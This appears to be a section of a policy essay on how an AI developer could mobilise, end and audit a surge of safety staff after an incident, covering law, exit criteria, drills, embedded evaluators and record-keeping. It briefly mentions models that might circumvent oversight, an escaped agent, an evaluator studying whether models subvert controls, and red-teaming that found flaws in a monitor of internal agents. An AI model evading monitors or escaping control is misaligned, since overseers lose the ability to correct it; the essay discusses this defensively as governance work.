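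### What a firm can copy and what needs law

Nuclear plants respond quickly mostly because of preparation that any company could do. They also answer to an outside authority that penalizes them for neglecting their plans, which a company cannot easily create for itself.

| Feature | What a firm can do itself | What needs law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | Put surge duty in contracts; pay people for being on call | Punishing someone who refuses, which a firm could do without |
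| Trained reserve | Train product engineers every quarter; keep a list of who is qualified for each role | Protecting the jobs of reservists who work for other employers |
| Authority to start | Have the chief executive sign a delegation in advance | Preventing executives from cancelling it whenever they like |
| Arrival times | Set them and measure them in unannounced drills | Making a missed target costly |
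| Help from outside | Sign standby contracts and agree on who commands | Limiting helpers' liability; ordering rivals to help |
| Keeping the plan going | Give it an owner and a budget | Making the right to operate depend on it |

Existing law provides a little of what the right-hand column lists. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. If the invented firm put its surge plan in its framework, it would probably become legally bound to follow it. But the firm could rewrite the framework, and $1 million is less than it expects its next model to earn in a day. A nuclear operator whose reactor could be closed has a much stronger reason to comply.

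A firm could use contracts to create a weaker version of a licence. The contracts might let large customers leave without a penalty, or require its insurer to raise its premium, if the firm fails a drill. These arrangements would work only if the other party enforced them. A customer who depends on the firm's models may prefer to overlook a failed drill. The NRC doesn't have this reason to be lenient, because it does not buy electricity from the plants it inspects.

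Licensing has its own risks. The essay on careful AI development describes biology laboratories whose leaders argue for the lowest safety category they can get. An AI developer might do the same with its emergency classes. Rules modelled on the NRC's could also be too slow, because a reactor changes little from year to year while a developer may replace its main model within months. A company that had to wait for approval of every change could end up following an outdated plan.

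A law could reduce that problem by specifying the required result and letting the company choose the method. It might require every shift to include someone with authority to activate the plan and a set number of trained responders to arrive within a time limit, and it might let an inspector test both without warning. The company could then change its teams, tools and training as often as it liked, provided the responders still arrived on time and could do the work.

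## Ending, rehearsing and checking a surge

A surge can fail by ending too early or by never ending. Without rules for when to stop, the timing will probably depend on how tired staff are and which launch is due.

Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, more than four people normally work. A company that covers night shifts with people who also work days can manage for a week or two, but should then expect more mistakes. Reassigned staff also know that their own projects have stalled.

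The former managers of staff moved into a surge also want them back. After last summer's incident, OpenAI had fixed only part of the problem when it had to decide how soon to resume training and testing the same models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that OpenAI's commitments to the state attorneys general cover this kind of decision, and that the nonprofit controlling the company must be accountable for it.

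Weaknesses also build up again after the extra people leave. Suppose that each month engineers at the invented firm introduce g new weaknesses and the standing staff fix a share d of all open ones. The number of open weaknesses then settles at g/d, however many the surge removed. With 60 new weaknesses a month and a repair rate of 10 per cent, that level is 600. The table shows how the number changes after a surge cuts it to 100.

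| What the firm changes permanently | After 6 months | After 12 months | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 334 | 459 | 600 |
| Repairs 20 per cent a month instead of 10 | 248 | 286 | 300 |
| Introduces 30 a month instead of 60 | 194 | 244 | 300 |

If the firm changes nothing, it loses more than two-thirds of the surge's benefit within a year. The figures treat all weaknesses as equally serious, which they aren't, but they help the firm decide what to keep. A rule that blocks outbound traffic by default or makes access expire prevents new weaknesses, and a larger standing team repairs them faster, while a one-off clean-up does neither.

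### Three forms of exit criteria

A company can end a surge when staff finish a task, when a measurement reaches a set level, or when a time limit passes without renewal.

| Form | Example at the invented firm | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finished task | A named manager has reapproved or deleted every account that can reach the model weights | Staff finish the list while the danger lies elsewhere |
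| Measured level | For four weeks, standing reviewers alone resolve flags faster than monitors raise them | The monitors miss a kind of problem, or reviewers dismiss flags too easily |
| Time limit with renewal | Each reassigned engineer goes home after 12 weeks unless the head of security renews the loan in writing | The date arrives before the repairs work |

Finishing a set task is the easiest end condition to verify, and it gives each team a clear goal. Anthropic's spring teams had their own exit criteria, but the drive as a whole overlooked evaluations. Before the last team leaves, someone therefore has to check whether the list of tasks still covers the danger that started the surge.

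An exit condition based on a measured level reflects the danger more directly, but the firm has to measure what will remain after the newcomers leave. In the earlier example, monitors raise 60 flags a week and standing reviewers resolve 40. If newcomers resolve another 40, the ratio of flags raised to flags resolved falls to 0.75, but it would return to 1.5 when they left. The exit level should also be stricter than the trigger of 1.2, because the backlog would still be growing at a ratio just below that.

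The firm's original criterion, that outside testers fail to reach the weights in two attempts a month apart, is a weak test. Testers with an even chance of succeeding each time would still fail both attempts a quarter of the time. If the attempts are independent, two failures rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only success rates above 78 per cent, while ten failures would rule out rates above 26 per cent. The firm would learn more from ten shorter attempts with different starting points, especially if it also recorded how far the testers got and how soon anyone noticed them.

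Anthropic also set a measurable test for completing its automated red-teaming project, which was that the findings had to be more substantial than those from bug bounties. Comparing the results with outsiders' work made it harder to simply declare success, though Anthropic still judged for itself which findings were more substantial.

A time limit protects staff from an endless emergency, but reaching it does not show that the danger has passed. The invented firm therefore applies the 12-week limit to each person's loan, not to the surge, so that when one engineer returns to her usual team, another can take her place.

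The firm should return people in groups. It might send back 100 of the 300, watch the ratio for two weeks, and then send back the next 100. Some of the added capacity should stay. In the example with 60 flags a week, the firm permanently needs 50% more reviewers and the 3 units of compute that monitor its research agents.

It should also repeat the exit test six months later and restart stage 1 if the result is much worse. Anthropic did something similar after it stopped running the check routinely. It repeated the check on a sample of training data and again found nothing.

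### What a rehearsal finds

A plan that lists 100 people for stage 1 doesn't show how many could do any work on the first day. Suppose the invented firm calls all 100 without warning. Ninety answer, 70 per cent of those can log in to the systems they need, and 60 per cent of those who log in find a task waiting, which leaves about 38 people at work. If the firm prepares enough tasks for everyone, the number rises to 63. Checking why the logins failed would explain most of the remaining gap.

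A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary crisis, is good at exposing disputes over authority, though it would not find an expired login. For example, the head of product may believe that her team is exempt from the surge, or two executives may each think they are the chief executive's deputy. An afternoon of discussion costs far less than a live drill, so the firm could hold a discussion every quarter and a live drill once or twice a year. At least one drill should cover the end of the surge, including removing newcomers' access and handing unfinished repairs to a named owner.

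Live tests of AI developers' defenses have found faults too. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. They tested only the software, but the people who would answer its alerts depend on those alerts arriving.

Evidence from tabletop exercises about AI crises is thinner. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies. It held another that September and used both to write a playbook on sharing information about such incidents. Gruetzemacher and three colleagues described patterns from 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players take the roles of governments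 and AI companies. Their account is based on facilitators' observations, and it concerns races between rivals more than the staffing of one company.

The only report that preparation helped in a real AI crisis comes from a memo written for an event in early 2026. The writer urged AI policy organisations to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when their subject would suddenly become the most important in the world. Each organisation was to list specific tasks for the one to three crises it thought most likely, update the list twice a year, and work backwards from it to find what was missing. When publishing the memo later, the writer mentioned in the introduction that some people had found planning inspired by it very helpful in responding to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

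That evidence is weak because it is second-hand and gives no names or examples, and because people who found the planning useless had less reason to write to its author. It also concerns policy organisations, whose work in a crisis is largely briefing officials. It gives an AI developer some reason to consider a drill, but includes no estimate of how much time the drill would save.

### Departing from the plan

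In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), the safety researcher Joshua Clymer sketched a strategy for a hypothetical responsible AI developer, but cautioned that a developer could not follow such a plan to the letter. He is surely right about the tasks, because nobody writing the plan a year ahead could know which server an intruder would reach, or whether a model would misbehave in training or while a customer was using it.

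Other parts of a surge plan depend much less on the details of the crisis. The duty officer can call in 20 people whether the firm faces a thief or an escaped agent, and newcomers' access expires in either case. The firm can treat these rules as fixed and the task list as a first draft.

Flexibility makes the plan harder to check. If the firm moves 60 people in the first week instead of the planned 100, outsiders cannot tell whether 60 were enough or the head of product refused to release the others. The commander should therefore record each departure from the plan on the day it happens, with the reason and the approver's name, because an explanation written after the crisis will be influenced by how the crisis turned out.

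### What the law reaches

European law comes closest to covering a surge. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory's management must oversee the allocation of resources, including staff, money, information and compute, to the people responsible for managing systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The amounts must be appropriate to the risk.

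| Text | Dates | Staffing and compute | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Both, in "appropriate" amounts | First report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; a team to handle security incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | No required level of either | A published account of how the developer responds to critical safety incidents; reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
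| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | No required level of either | Similar to California's, with reports within 72 hours |

None of the three texts requires a surge plan. Under the European wording, though, a regulator could ask whether an allocation that was "appropriate" in a quiet month is still appropriate after a break-in, and a company with a surge plan would have an answer ready. But signing the Code is voluntary, and a company and a regulator could easily disagree about what "appropriate" means.

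California requires a developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A firm that included its surge plan in the framework could still weaken the plan, but it would have to publish and justify any material change.

A developer that wanted its surge plan to be legally binding would have to put the plan in the document it wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California's SB 53 and EU law. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi describes the two as one submission for the law and another "for real". A surge plan that appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which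 is voluntary, might not bind Anthropic under SB 53.

Court cases may eventually reveal more than published frameworks do. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim. If the case proceeds, the state could demand internal records showing what OpenAI knew and whom it assigned to respond, but probably long after the events.

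### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company could check a surge while it is happening. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

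METR's access came closer to the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six members received company computers, office space and the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, and METR may say whether it thinks they were justified.

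The arrangement soon produced an assessment that outsiders could read but not fully check. METR explained in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which kinds are missing.

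The same problem could affect a report on a surge. Anthropic counts information about compute as commercially sensitive, so it might redact how much compute moved to safety work. A company could avoid this by agreeing beforehand that evaluators may publish percentages, since a rival would learn much less from those than from the number of chips.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. The table compares these agreements with METR's work at Anthropic.

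| Evaluator and host | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in set categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Restrictions on using what staff say |
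| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

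The Transluce pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It accepts no payment, and it will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted findings.

Critics consider these terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the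 company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI often approves the individual evaluators and chooses which staff they meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of the magazine's description.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. Such access may be enough for studying a model's behavior, but it is less suitable for checking a surge, because evidence that a manager had refused to release her engineers might be in internal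 messages.

thezvi identifies a more basic gap, which is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI and Transluce do intend to hold a longer assessment in early 2027 that would include how test results affect decisions to release models. For now, METR's agreement with Anthropic is the only one whose subject clearly includes a company's safety practices, so it is the best existing place to check a surge.

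The length of an assessment also matters, because a six-week pilot could begin and end between two surges. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have a regulator's legal powers behind them, whereas Anthropic can change its arrangement with METR. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' access, funding and independence.

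### Records to keep

Evaluators also need records short enough to review. Mother Jones notes that the team investigating the Hugging Face breach had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement the team considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A short log written during a surge would be easier to check afterwards than millions of messages.

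Anthropic's public log of its safety goals is a useful model. The company dates and explains each change and archives the earlier goals. In July it even recorded the correction of a mistyped deadline. All full-time employees can read the unredacted version, so many people could notice a false entry. Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027.

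The invented firm could protect its log from later rewriting by sending its auditor a cryptographic hash every day. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one word of the file would produce a different code. The auditor could then confirm that an entry had not changed, without having seen it at the time. It would not prove that the entry was true, so the auditor would still need to compare it with payroll data, login records and the scheduler's logs. These records would show whether the firm had followed its plan:

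- the evidence for the trigger, when it appeared and who saw it
- every request to activate a stage, including refusals, with the time of the answer
- the number of people in safety and in security each week, from a month before the surge until six months after it, and the teams they came from
- the share of compute that safety and security jobs used, and how long they waited for it
- each launch or training run that the firm delayed, with the old and new dates
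- newcomers' access, with the dates when it began and ended
- each departure from the plan, with the reason and the approver
- the results of exit tests, including failed ones, and of the repeat test six months later
- the results of each drill and the date when someone fixed each fault it found
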